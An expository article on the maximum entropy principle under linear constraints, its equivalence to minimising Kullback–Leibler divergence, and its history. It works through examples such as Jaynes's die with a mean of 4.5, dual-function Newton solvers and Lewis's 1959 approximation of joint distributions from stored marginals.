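# Maximum entropy under linear constraints and its justification by minimum discrimination information

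## Entropy, discrimination information and linear constraints

The principle of maximum entropy is a rule for choosing one probability distribution when the known facts fit many. For example, a physicist may know the average energy of the molecules in a gas but not how many molecules have each energy, and a doctor may know how common fever and rash each are but not how often they occur together. Among the distributions that agree with the facts, the rule selects the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this as a general method of inference in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). Shore and Johnson's *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (1978) lists uses in thermodynamics, reliability estimation, traffic networks and stock market analysis.

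Discrimination information measures how far one distribution is from another. Among the distributions that satisfy the constraints, the one with the greatest entropy is also the closest, by this measure, to equal probabilities for all outcomes. Several of the best-known arguments for the maximum entropy rule use this equivalence. It lets us replace the question of why we should use entropy with two more definite ones, why we should stay close to a starting distribution at all and why we should measure closeness this way.

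### Distributions and linear constraints

Take n possible outcomes, numbered 1 to n. A distribution p gives outcome i a probability pᵢ; no pᵢ is negative, and together they add up to one. A linear constraint fixes the expected value of some function f of the outcome:

p₁f(1) + p₂f(2) + … + pₙf(n) = c

The constraint is linear because each probability enters this equation only multiplied by a known number. For a die with a known average, f(i) = i. The requirement that the probabilities add up to one is also linear, with f equal to 1 everywhere and c = 1. The feasible set consists of all distributions that satisfy the given constraints.

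A known marginal probability is also a linear constraint. Miller and Goodman (2013), in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm For Finding Bayesian Probabilities from Marginal Constraints*, which dates from a 1990 conference on uncertainty in AI, consider yes-or-no attributes. Three attributes, F₁, F₂ and F₃, have eight joint outcomes, ordered from "none present" to "all present". The marginal probability of F₁ is the sum of the last four outcome probabilities, so f takes the values 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. For F₁ and F₃ together, f takes the values 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1. Miller and Goodman stack these rows into a matrix A, add a row of ones, and write the constraints as Az = b, where z lists the unknown probabilities and b the known values. With three rows and eight unknowns, five degrees of freedom remain. Twenty attributes have 1,048,576 joint outcomes, but their twenty separate marginals and the row of ones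 supply only 21 equations.

A conditional probability looks like a ratio, which is not linear, but one multiplication repairs that. Diagnostic programs of the 1970s and 1980s used rules such as "if fever and rash, then measles", with a weight that one can read as the probability of measles given fever and rash. Suppose the weight is 0.8. Then

P(fever, rash, measles) − 0.8 × P(fever, rash) = 0

and this is a linear constraint with c = 0. The function f equals 0.2 for patients with all three, −0.8 for patients with fever and rash but no measles, and 0 for everyone else. The linear version is very slightly weaker than the original statement, since it also holds when nobody has fever and rash, a case in which the conditional probability has no value.

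The set of distributions that satisfy linear constraints is convex, because if p and r both give f the expected value c, so does any weighted average of p and r. Shore and Johnson also admit inequalities, such as "the mean is at least 2", which keep the set convex. Many natural conditions, such as independence, are not linear, and the distributions that satisfy them need not form a convex set. For example, two coins that always both land heads are trivially independent, and so are two coins that always both land tails. In an equal mixture of these two distributions, each coin lands heads half the time but the coins always agree, so they are not independent.

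A feasible set can also be empty, in which case neither form of the rule yields a distribution. Goldman and Rivest point out in *Making Maximum Entropy Computations Easier By Adding Extra Constraints* that marginals from a single body of data always agree with one another, whereas asking experts for subjective estimates is a well-known way to get constraints that no distribution satisfies.

### Entropy and distance from equal probabilities

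The entropy of p is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the sum over all outcomes, natural logarithms, and 0 log 0 counted as 0. It is 0 when one outcome is certain. The quantity comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where it has a concrete meaning. Suppose someone wants to encode outcomes as strings of zeros and ones, with no codeword the beginning of another. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, prove that the average codeword must have at least H(p) digits, and that some code manages fewer than H(p) + 1. They take logarithms to base 2, as the theorem requires; dividing a natural-log entropy by 0.693 converts it.

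Discrimination information compares p with a second distribution q, the reference distribution:

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Terms with pᵢ = 0 count as 0, and D is infinite if qᵢ = 0 for some outcome with pᵢ > 0. The name makes sense if we think of using data to tell p and q apart. Each time outcome i occurs, the odds in favour of p are multiplied by pᵢ/qᵢ, so the log odds change by log(pᵢ/qᵢ). If the data come from p, D(p‖q) is the average increase per observation. Kullback and Leibler (1951) addressed this problem in *On information and sufficiency*, where they wrote that, for a statistician, two populations differ according to how hard it is to discriminate between them with the best test.

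D is never negative. The proof needs only the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which holds because the curve log x touches the straight line x − 1 at x = 1 and lies below it everywhere else. Summing over the outcomes with pᵢ > 0,

−D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ ≤ 1 − 1 = 0

The last step holds because the pᵢ in the sum add up to one and the qᵢ to at most one. If D is zero, every ratio qᵢ/pᵢ in the sum must equal 1, so q has no probability left for any other outcome. Therefore D(p‖q) = 0 only when p and q are the same.

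Unlike a distance, D is not symmetric, and D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ. Let u be the equiprobable distribution on three outcomes and p = (0, 0.7, 0.3). Then D(p‖u) is 0.488, while D(u‖p) is infinite, since p gives outcome 1 probability zero and a single occurrence of it would refute p. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, notes that D is not a metric but derives many geometric results by treating it like a squared distance.

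The link between the two quantities takes one line. Put q = u, so that every qᵢ is 1/n:

D(p‖u) = Σ pᵢ log(n pᵢ) = log n + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ = log n − H(p)

Since D(p‖u) cannot be negative, H(p) is at most log n, and only the equiprobable distribution reaches it. And since log n does not depend on p, whatever raises H lowers D(p‖u) by the same amount. Over any feasible set, then, the distribution with the greatest entropy and the distribution nearest to u are the same distribution. (Miller and Goodman print the constant as 2ⁿ for their 2ⁿ outcomes, where it should be log 2ⁿ. The slip is harmless, because a constant cannot move a minimum.)

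If the feasible set defined by the linear constraints is not empty, it contains exactly one distribution of maximum entropy. A maximizer exists because H is continuous and the feasible set is closed and bounded. It is unique because t log t is strictly convex, so the midpoint of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. If two different feasible distributions both had the greatest entropy, their midpoint would also be feasible and would have greater entropy than either.

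### Three outcomes with a mean of 2.3

The smallest interesting case has outcomes 1, 2 and 3 and a known mean of 2.3. Equal probabilities would give a mean of 2, so they are not available. The two equations

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1 and p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ = 2.3

leave one number free. Call it s = p₁. Subtraction gives p₂ = 0.7 − 2s and p₃ = 0.3 + s, and none of the three may be negative, so s runs from 0 to 0.35. The feasible set is the straight segment from (0, 0.7, 0.3) to (0.35, 0, 0.65). It is a wide one: outcome 2 could have any probability from 0 to 0.7. Five points along it:

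| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | H(p) | D(p‖u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.488 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.943 | 0.155 |
| 0.195 | 0.310 | 0.495 | 1.030 | 0.069 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.898 | 0.201 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.647 | 0.451 |

In every row the last two columns add up to log 3 = 1.099, apart from rounding. The middle row is the solution. To find it, set the derivative of H with respect to s to zero, which gives

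(0.7 − 2s)² = s(0.3 + s), or 3s² − 3.1s + 0.49 = 0

The root between 0 and 0.35 is s = 0.1948. The left-hand equation is p₂² = p₁p₃, so each probability is a constant multiple, here about 1.594, of the one before it. The method of multipliers produces the same pattern for any number of outcomes.

If the data come from the solution, each observation adds 0.069 on average to the log odds against equal probabilities. Since log 20 is 3.0, the odds reach 20 to 1 after about 44 observations on average. With data from the first row, it would take about six. So of all the distributions with a mean of 2.3, maximizing entropy gives the one that is hardest to tell apart from equal probabilities.

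The order of the arguments also matters here. Minimising D(u‖p) along the same segment gives (0.2045, 0.2910, 0.5045), which is close but not equal to the maximum entropy distribution. Only D(p‖u), with the reference u as the second argument, reduces to entropy.

There are reasonable-looking ways to stay near equal probabilities other than minimising D. Miller and Goodman list four properties of D(p‖u): it is convex, it treats all outcomes alike, it is smallest at the equiprobable distribution, and it is largest when one outcome is certain. They point out that the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of Σ pᵢ², has all four. They prefer the length because it is faster to minimise, with a single matrix formula instead of an iterative search. When they drew random pairs of distributions with between 4 and 16,384 outcomes, the two measures agreed about 93% of the time on which of the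 pair was nearer to equal.

On the three-outcome problem the shorter-vector rule gives (0.183, 0.333, 0.483), again close to the maximum entropy solution. But if the mean is raised to 2.8, the matrix formula gives (−0.067, 0.333, 0.733), and the negative probability has to be corrected by hand. Miller and Goodman report that negative values seldom occurred. Maximum entropy gives (0.026, 0.147, 0.826). Its probabilities are never negative, and they are never zero for outcomes that the constraints leave possible, because the slope of −p log p is infinite at p = 0 and giving such an outcome a little probability always raises the entropy. This is an advantage, but it doesn't prove that entropy is the right choice. The four properties do not single out entropy, so an argument for the rule needs something more.

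### Where the rule and its names came from

Physicists maximised entropy long before anyone treated it as a rule of inference. In *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), an online notebook, the statistician Cosma Shalizi traces the practice to Ludwig Boltzmann and J. Willard Gibbs. Gibbs used it as a calculating device. To get a convenient distribution for a very large collection of particles, he fixed the expected values of quantities such as energy, rather than their actual values, and took the distribution with the greatest entropy.

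Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and, according to Holmes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, thought it the most important piece of science since the Dirac equation. Shannon's entropy has the same formula as Gibbs's. Jaynes concluded that the formula measures missing information in general, and that statistical mechanics is one application of a rule for reasoning from partial knowledge. His 1957 paper describes the maximum entropy distribution as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Shannon had urged moderation the year before, in a short piece about the bandwagon forming around his theory.

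The other form of the rule came from statistics. In his book *Information Theory and Statistics* (1959), which followed his 1951 paper with Richard Leibler, Solomon Kullback proposed choosing the distribution with the least discrimination information from a given reference distribution. Shore and Johnson credit him with the idea and say he called it both "minimum directed divergence" and "minimum discrimination information". His rule is more general than maximum entropy because the reference distribution need not be uniform.

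The quantity D has since been called Kullback–Leibler divergence, I-divergence, relative entropy, information gain and expected weight of evidence. Shore and Johnson call it "cross-entropy", a term they credit to the statistician I. J. Good. This term can be misleading because many later writers use it for −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which equals H(p) + D(p‖q).

The term "principle of least information" is used in the literature on expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. Miller and Goodman use it (they spell it "principal") and call it well founded, citing P. M. Lewis's 1959 paper on storing distributions and Kurt Konolige's 1979 appendix to a report on a mineral exploration program. Lemmer and Barth (1982), in *Efficient Minimum Information Updating for Bayesian Inferencing in Expert Systems*, use "minimum information" in the same sense. "Information" here means D(p‖u),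 the information p adds to the uniform distribution u, so minimizing it is the same as maximizing entropy.

### A rule of belief and a way of approximating

The papers that Miller and Goodman cite use the rule in two different ways, and an argument that supports one use may give little support to the other.

Lewis considered how to store a distribution that is fully known but whose table is too large to keep. His approach is to store a few averages or marginals and rebuild the distribution from them when it is needed. Suppose the true distribution in the three-outcome case is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and only its mean, 2.3, is stored. Maximum entropy then gives (0.195, 0.310, 0.495). The discrimination information D from the true distribution to the rebuilt one is 0.087, which equals the difference between their entropies, 1.030 − 0.943, for reasons that Csiszár's geometry explains. If this error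 is too large, storing another average or marginal can reduce it.

In Jaynes's use there is no table. Only the mean is known, and the rule is supposed to determine what probabilities to believe. Holmes argues that equal probabilities are the least prejudiced choice when one has no information, and that when one has some, one should use all of it and nothing else. Choosing equal probabilities has its own difficulties, since they depend on how one lists the outcomes. Expert systems extend the reasoning to a reference distribution that is not uniform. Lemmer and Barth start from a specialist's prior distribution and, when uncertain evidence arrives, move to the nearest distribution that agrees with it. Nobody can compute the error in these uses, so the rule has to be justified by argument. One early user, quoted by Shore and Johnson, accepted this cheerfully and called the method "a reasonable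 and systematic way of throwing up our hands".

Shalizi is much less forgiving. He accepts the rule in statistical mechanics, as a short cut to exact calculations that give nearly the same result, but rejects it as a general method for learning from data. Part of his complaint is that a linear constraint fixes an expected value, while people usually have only the average of some observations, and he sees nothing in logic or probability theory that justifies equating the two. In the three-outcome case, suppose the 2.3 came from twenty spins of a three-way spinner. A perfectly even spinner would produce an average that high or higher about one time in fifteen, so equal probabilities are still plausible, yet the constraint excludes them before the rule is applied. With twenty thousand spins, sampling error would no longer be much of a concern.

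## A die whose average throw is 4.5

In lectures at Brandeis in 1962, Jaynes set a problem that courses on the maximum entropy rule still use. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports a single fact about it: the average was 4.5, where an honest die would give about 3.5. As Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates the question, what probability should each number of spots have on the next toss? If one takes 4.5 as the expected value, the step that Shalizi disputes, the constraint is

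p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅ + 6p₆ = 4.5

The probabilities must also add up to one, which leaves four degrees of freedom. A die that shows only fours and fives, each half the time, satisfies both equations, and so does a die that never shows a one or a two but is otherwise fair.

### The exponential form

Lagrange's method gives each constraint a weight, its multiplier, and adds the weighted constraints to the quantity one wants to maximise. Call the multiplier of the mean λ and that of the total μ. The Lagrangian is

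L = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + μ(Σ pₖ − 1) + λ(Σ k pₖ − 4.5)

Wherever both constraints hold, the added terms vanish and L is simply the entropy. Setting the derivative with respect to each pₖ to zero gives one equation per face:

−log pₖ − 1 + μ + λk = 0

Hence pₖ = exp(μ − 1) exp(λk). The first factor is the same for every face, and it has to make the probabilities add up to one, so

pₖ = exp(λk) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = exp(λ) + exp(2λ) + … + exp(6λ)

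This is the exponential form. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, calls Z the partition function, a name from statistical mechanics. Setting x = exp(λ) gives pₖ = xᵏ/Z, so each face is x times as probable as the one before it. The probabilities of the three outcomes with a mean of 2.3 also had a constant ratio.

Only x is still unknown. The mean is 4.5 when Σ (k − 4.5)xᵏ = 0, and dividing this by x and doubling it gives

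3x⁵ + x⁴ − x³ − 3x² − 5x − 7 = 0

The signs of the coefficients change only once, so by Descartes' rule of signs there is exactly one positive root. It is x ≈ 1.449, which makes λ ≈ 0.371 and Z ≈ 26.66. The first row of this table gives the resulting probabilities, and the other rows give three rivals that also have a mean of 4.5:

| Distribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
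| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 1.614 |
| Straight line | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 | 1.595 |
| Fair over 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Fours and fives only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |

A fair die has an entropy of log 6 = 1.792, so the discrimination information of the maximum entropy distribution relative to equal probabilities is 0.178. The rival distributions come from a blog post, huijzer.xyz's *maximum entropy*, which credits Jaynes with the straight line pₖ = (12k − 7)/210. The line's entropy is close to the maximum, and Miller and Goodman's shorter-vector rule gives the same line for this die.

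The distribution where the derivative is zero must be the maximum, rather than a minimum or a saddle point. The feasible set is convex, so it contains the straight line from this distribution to any other feasible one. Entropy is strictly concave along that line and starts with zero slope, so it decreases all the way.

The Lagrangian needs no terms to keep the probabilities from going negative, because the solution is exponential and therefore positive. As with three outcomes, the underlying reason is the infinite slope of −p log p at zero. For example, mixing one per cent of the maximum entropy distribution into a die that is fair over 3 to 6 raises the entropy from 1.386 to 1.395, which is about four per cent of the gain from switching to the maximum entropy distribution entirely. *Constrained Optimization via Constraint-Induced Geometry* (2025) uses the same property to leave out the multipliers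 for non-negativity in a numerical method for problems of this kind.

The argument needs a feasible distribution to move towards that gives every face positive probability. One exists for any mean strictly between 1 and 6, because the mean of the exponential form rises continuously from 1 to 6 as x goes from zero to infinity.

### The dual function

The polynomial was a convenience of the die. A method that works for any linear constraint comes from comparing a feasible distribution p with a member p_λ of the exponential family, where λ can be any number at all. Since log p_λ(k) = λk − log Z(λ) and p has a mean of 4.5,

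D(p‖p_λ) = Σ pₖ log pₖ − 4.5λ + log Z(λ)

Now define F(λ) = log Z(λ) − 4.5λ. The equation becomes

F(λ) = H(p) + D(p‖p_λ)

F is the dual function. Discrimination information is never negative, so every value of F is an upper bound on the entropy of every feasible distribution. The entropy equals the bound only when p and p_λ are the same distribution, which happens at λ = 0.371. The maximum entropy is therefore the minimum of F, which reduces a problem with six unknowns and two constraints to an unconstrained problem with one unknown.

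Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Maximum Entropy Distributions*, prove the identity for any finite set of outcomes. They conclude that if a search stops early at some λ, F exceeds its minimum by exactly the discrimination information from the true solution to the distribution at that λ.

The derivatives of F have simple meanings. Differentiating log Z gives Σ k exp(λk)/Z, which is the mean of p_λ, so

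F′(λ) = (mean of p_λ) − 4.5 and F″(λ) = variance of p_λ

The first derivative of F is the error in the mean. The second derivative is the variance, which is positive, so F is convex and has a single minimum, where the error is zero. Newton's method approximates F by the parabola with the same value, slope and curvature at the current point and moves to the parabola's minimum, which adds (4.5 − mean)/variance to λ. Starting from equal probabilities, the first step is 1/2.917 = 0.343.

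| Step | λ | Mean | Variance | F(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.5000 | 2.917 | 1.79176 |
| 1 | 0.34286 | 4.4341 | 2.375 | 1.61451 |
| 2 | 0.37059 | 4.4990 | 2.299 | 1.61358 |
| 3 | 0.37105 | 4.5000 | 2.298 | 1.61358 |

After one step, F exceeds its minimum by 0.00093. By Straszak and Vishnoi's bound, the absolute errors in the six probabilities add up to at most the square root of twice this excess, which is 0.043. They actually add up to 0.037.

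The method can diverge from a bad starting point. At λ = 4 nearly all the probability is on six, the variance is only 0.019, and the first step takes λ to about −74. The variance there is so small that the next step would be of the order of 10³². The usual remedy is a backtracking line search, which halves a step until it reduces F by enough. After four halvings, the first step ends at λ = −0.87, where F is 3.58, down from 6.02 at λ = 4, and the search converges from there.

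The same minimisation also gives the maximum likelihood estimate of λ. Suppose someone is sure that the die belongs to the exponential family but doesn't know λ, and has seen N throws with an average of 4.5. The logarithm of the probability of those throws is N(4.5λ − log Z(λ)), or −N F(λ), so the λ that minimises F makes the throws most probable. Csiszár observes in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background* that algorithms for one problem therefore also solve the other. This is useful for computing, but it is a weak argument for the maximum entropy rule, because maximum likelihood picks a member of the exponential family only after someone has chosen that family.

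### What the multiplier measures

The multiplier is also the price of the constraint. Write D(c) for the smallest discrimination information from equal probabilities among distributions with mean c. It equals log 6 minus the minimum of log Z(λ) − cλ. If c changes slightly, the best λ changes too, but at the minimum a small change in λ has no first-order effect. What remains is

dD/dc = λ

For the die, D(4.5) = 0.178 and λ = 0.371, so raising the mean to 4.6 should add about 0.037 to D. The exact increase is 0.039, because λ rises to 0.416 as the mean increases. If a die has the maximum entropy probabilities for a mean of 4.5, it takes about 17 throws, on average, to build up odds of 20 to 1 against a fair die. For a mean of 4.6, it takes about 14. λ is zero at a mean of 3.5, because equal probabilities already satisfy the constraint, and negative below 3.5.

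### A mean of 6, and a mean of 7

Only one distribution has a mean of exactly 6, the one that is certain to show a six. Its entropy is zero and nothing is left to choose. Yet Lagrange's equations have no solution, because they contain the logarithms of five probabilities that have to be zero. The dual function becomes

F(λ) = log(1 + exp(−λ) + … + exp(−5λ))

which falls towards zero as λ grows and never gets there. Csiszár's account covers this case: when no feasible distribution is free of zeros, the solution is a limit of members of the exponential family and not a member itself.

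Close to the boundary, a solution exists but its multiplier is large. The die needs λ = 2.40 for a mean of 5.9, 4.62 for 5.99 and 6.91 for 5.999. Straszak and Vishnoi point out that averages of real samples often fall near or on the boundary (two sixes in two throws average 6), and that an algorithm needs a limit on how far to search. An earlier bound on the multiplier, log n divided by the distance to the boundary, gives 1,792 at a mean of 5.999, where the true value is about 7, and is infinite at 6.

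Their own theorem shows that, for a broad class of constraints, some set of multipliers brings F within ε of its minimum and has a size that grows only polynomially in the number of constraints and in log(1/ε), wherever the required means lie. For the die with a mean of 6, λ = 14 is enough to bring F within a millionth of zero. The theorem can't extend to all constraints, because they also construct sets of outcomes for which every nearly optimal multiplier vector is exponentially large.

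The dual function can show that a mean of 7 is impossible without a search for feasible distributions. F(λ) is at least as great as the entropy of any feasible distribution, and entropy is never negative, so a negative value of F at any choice of multipliers proves that no feasible distribution exists. With 7 in place of 4.5, F(1) = −0.544. A solver that kept minimizing F would send λ to infinity while F fell without limit. A die obviously cannot average 7, but the same test works when a contradiction is harder to see, as it might be among forty overlapping estimates from several experts.

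One remedy is to let the constraint give way. Instead of insisting on a mean of 7, minimise

(mean − 7)²/(2ρ) + D(p‖u)

where ρ expresses how much error one tolerates. With ρ = 1 the answer has a mean of 5.65 and gives the six a probability of 0.74; as ρ shrinks, the answer moves towards a certain six. In the dual, this adds ρλ²/2 to F, which then always has a minimum. Barnfield, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale-Shape Dual Newton Method for Entropic Least Squares*, study the general problem of this type, and *Generalized maximum entropy estimation* (2017) likewise treats constraints whose values carry noise. Someone who softens constraints in this way does have to choose ρ, and nothing in the maximum entropy rule says what it should be.

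### Several constraints and an unequal reference

With constraints on the expected values of functions f₁, …, fₘ, the Lagrangian gains one multiplier for each, and the same steps lead to

pᵢ = exp(λ₁f₁(i) + … + λₘfₘ(i)) / Z

The dual function is log Z minus the sum of each multiplier times the required expected value of its function. Its derivative with respect to λⱼ is the jth expected value minus the required one, and its Hessian is the covariance matrix of the functions. If one constraint repeats another, that matrix has no inverse and many sets of multipliers give the same distribution, so it is best to drop the duplicate before using Newton's method.

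Suppose the die has a mean of 4.5 and is also known to show a six exactly one time in six. The second constraint fixes the mean of a function that equals 1 for a six and 0 otherwise. The solution is (0.024, 0.050, 0.103, 0.214, 0.442, 0.167), with multipliers 0.727 for the mean and −1.703 for the six. Each face from 2 to 5 is 2.07 times as probable as the one before it. The second multiplier reduces the probability of a six to 18% of the value that would continue this pattern. The entropy drops from 1.614 to 1.463, since an additional constraint can never raise the maximum.

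A constraint can fix the average of a function of the outcome instead of the average outcome itself. Jaynes gives the example of an impurity atom that can sit at any of many evenly spaced sites in a crystal, where X-ray measurements show that a certain cosine of its position has averaged 0.3. The probability of a site is then proportional to exp(0.63 × cosine). From this distribution he predicts that the square of the corresponding sine, which governs whether the atom reflects a neutron, is 0.48, compared with 0.50 if all sites were equally probable. The standard deviation is 0.35, so he concludes that no accurate estimate is possible. With an average cosine of 0.95, the prediction is 0.09 and the standard deviation only 0.12. He argues that the maximum entropy rule gives reliable predictions only for quantities on which its distribution is sharply peaked. It therefore predicts the die's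 next throw poorly, with an expected value of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

An unequal reference distribution q changes very little in the mathematics. Minimising D(p‖q) under the same constraint gives

pₖ = qₖ exp(λk) / Z(λ), with Z(λ) = Σ qₖ exp(λk)

and the minimum of log Z(λ) − 4.5λ is now minus the smallest discrimination information. Suppose an earlier study of the die suggested q = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5). This distribution already has a mean of 4.5, so λ is zero and the rule returns q unchanged, even though its entropy, 1.498, is lower than that of Jaynes's solution. The maximum entropy answer to the die problem therefore depends on starting from equal probabilities.

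When the mean is revised in steps, the exponents add. Someone who moves from equal probabilities to a mean of 4.5 and later learns that the mean is 4.6 multiplies by exp(0.371k) and then by exp(0.045k), which gives the same result as going straight to 4.6. A reference probability of zero stays zero through every revision, because no multiplier can raise it. Shore and Johnson take a zero to mean that the outcome is impossible, so they require the reference distribution to be positive everywhere.

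### The cost of many outcomes

Each Newton step needs Z, the means and the covariances, which are all sums over every outcome. With n outcomes and m constraints, this takes roughly n × m² multiplications, plus about m³ to solve for the step. For a million outcomes and twenty constraints, that is about 400 million multiplications, which take a laptop around a second. Forty yes-or-no attributes have about a trillion joint outcomes, so a step with the same number of constraints would take about a million times as long.

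Goldman (1987), in *Efficient Methods for Calculating Maximum Entropy Distributions*, notes that when the constraints are marginals, the solution is a product of factors, one for each marginal, so a program can store the factors instead of the full table. Adding up the products still takes exponential time, and Goldman describes a trick by Peter Cheeseman that reduces the work. Suppose that six binary attributes A to F have marginals for AB, ACD, DE and AEF. Adding up the 64 products directly takes 193 multiplications. But only one factor involves C, so a program can sum that factor over C first and keep a small table for A and D. It then sums over D and continues through the remaining attributes, using 21 multiplications in total. The saving depends on how the constraints overlap, because with enough overlap the intermediate tables become large.

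*Entropy, Optimization and Counting* (2013) later made the connection with summation precise for very large discrete sets, where giving each outcome its own unknown makes the problem prohibitively large. The paper shows that, for its class of constraints, one can find the multipliers in polynomial time if one can evaluate the weighted sum Z quickly. Conversely, a fast way of finding maximum entropy distributions would essentially yield a fast way of evaluating such sums. The spanning trees of a network, the sets of links that connect every point without forming a loop, are a favourable case. Their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network, yet a single determinant gives the weighted sum over all of them.

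Solvers published in 2025 and 2026 still minimise the dual function, mostly by Newton's method. *Sparse and low-rank kinetic distribution estimation* (2026) estimates the distribution of particle velocities on a three-dimensional grid. It minimises the discrimination information from a known distribution, subject to constraints on a few averages, so the dual has far fewer unknowns than the grid has points. It finds the multipliers by Newton's method with backtracking, starting from the solution of a system of linear equations. *Dual formulation of the maximum entropy method applied to analytic continuation* (2025) takes a similar approach to reconstructing spectra from quantum simulations, with one unknown per data point instead of one per frequency.

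Part of the remaining trouble is that the largest double-precision number is near 10³⁰⁸, so exp(λf) overflows once λf passes about 709. When the total probability is fixed, subtracting the largest exponent from all of them before exponentiating, and adding it back to log Z afterwards, prevents this. The probabilities are ratios, so the shift cancels. Barnfield and colleagues treat problems such as image reconstruction, where the total is unknown and determined by the exponentials, so the shift no longer cancels. They make the total a separate unknown beside the multipliers and prove that their version of Newton's method then converges from any starting point, with an error that shrinks at least geometrically and much faster near the solution. If the total is known to be one, as for a die, the extra unknown drops out and the method reduces to Newton's method on the multipliers alone.

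## Lewis 1959: storing a joint distribution by its parts

The full table for n yes-or-no variables takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, since the probabilities sum to 1. For twenty variables that is over a million, more than a computer of 1959 could hold in its main memory. Lewis's paper of that year, *Approximating Probability Distributions to Reduce Storage Requirements*, proposed storing only the marginals of small groups of variables and rebuilding the table from them. With twenty variables, the marginals of all 190 pairs take 210 numbers. The marginals of a chain of nineteen pairs, each sharing a variable with the next, take 39.

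The rebuilt table is usually wrong, so Lewis needed a way to measure the error. With P as the true distribution and P′ as the approximation, he used

D(P‖P′) = Σ P log P − Σ P log P′

Chow and Liu (1968), in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, report Lewis's reason for using D: it is the difference between the information in P and the information that P′ contains about P. In coding terms, an efficient code for P′ gives outcome x a codeword of length about −log P′(x), so D(P‖P′) is the average extra length per outcome from using that code when the outcomes come from P.

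The maximum entropy rule minimises D(p‖u), where p is the distribution sought and u is the uniform distribution. Lewis's measure instead puts the true distribution first and the candidate second. It does not involve the uniform distribution, but entropy still enters through a cancellation.

### Two marginals that share a variable

Suppose there are three variables and one stores P₁₂, the marginal of the first two, and P₂₃, the marginal of the last two. The rebuilt distribution is

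P′(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P₁₂(x₁, x₂) P₂₃(x₂, x₃) / P₂(x₂)

P₂ takes no extra storage, because summing P₁₂ over x₁ gives it. Summing P′ over x₃ turns P₂₃ into P₂, which cancels the denominator and leaves P₁₂. Similarly, summing P′ over x₁ leaves P₂₃. So P′ is a proper distribution and reproduces both stored marginals. Chow and Liu call a product with this property a product approximation. Under P′, x₁ and x₃ are independent given x₂.

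The logarithm of P′ is log P₁₂ + log P₂₃ − log P₂, and each of these terms depends only on variables inside one stored pair. Its average is therefore the same under every distribution that has the stored marginals. P and P′ both have them, so

Σ P log P′ = Σ P′ log P′ = −H(P′)

and Lewis's measure becomes

D(P‖P′) = H(P′) − H(P)

Since D is never negative, P′ has at least as much entropy as P, with equality only if the two are the same. The argument depends only on P's two marginals, so it holds for every distribution that has them. P′ is therefore the maximum entropy distribution for these constraints, and the proof needs no Lagrange multipliers. The same cancellation explains why the error in the three-outcome example with a mean of 2.3 was a difference of entropies.

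Perez and Studený (2007) give a numerical example in *Comparison of Two Methods for Approximation of Probability Distributions with Prescribed Marginals*. Their P₁₂ assigns 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 3/8 to the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11, and their P₂₃ assigns 1/4, 1/8, 1/4 and 3/8. P₂ is then 3/8 for 0 and 5/8 for 1, and the rebuilt probability of 000 is (1/4)(1/4)/(3/8) = 1/6. The table lists P′ beside one distribution P that has the same two marginals.

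| Outcome | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| P′ | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The entropy of P is 1.5596 and that of P′ is 1.9802. The difference, 0.4206, equals the sum of P log(P/P′) over the outcomes. In P, the first and third variables always agree when x₂ is 0 and are never both 0 when x₂ is 1. P′ preserves neither pattern, so the error is large.

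### Which marginals to store

In Lewis's result, P′ is the candidate with the greatest entropy when the marginals are fixed. When choosing which marginals to store, however, the error H(P′) − H(P) is smallest for the set whose P′ has the least entropy, because H(P) does not depend on the choice.

The two steps are compatible because we maximise entropy over the distributions that agree with a given set of facts, to avoid adding any dependence those facts do not require, and then minimise it over the sets of facts we might store, to find the set that rules out the most. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, derive both steps from the single aim of finding the shortest description of the data. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) credits the combined principle to a 1997 paper by Zhu and others.

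For Perez and Studený's P, the options look like this:

| Stored marginals | Numbers stored | H(P′) | D(P‖P′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three single variables | 3 | 2.048 | 0.488 |
| Pairs 1–2 and 1–3 | 5 | 2.014 | 0.454 |
| Pairs 1–2 and 2–3 | 5 | 1.980 | 0.421 |
| All three pairs | 6 | 1.978 | 0.418 |
| The full table | 7 | 1.560 | 0 |

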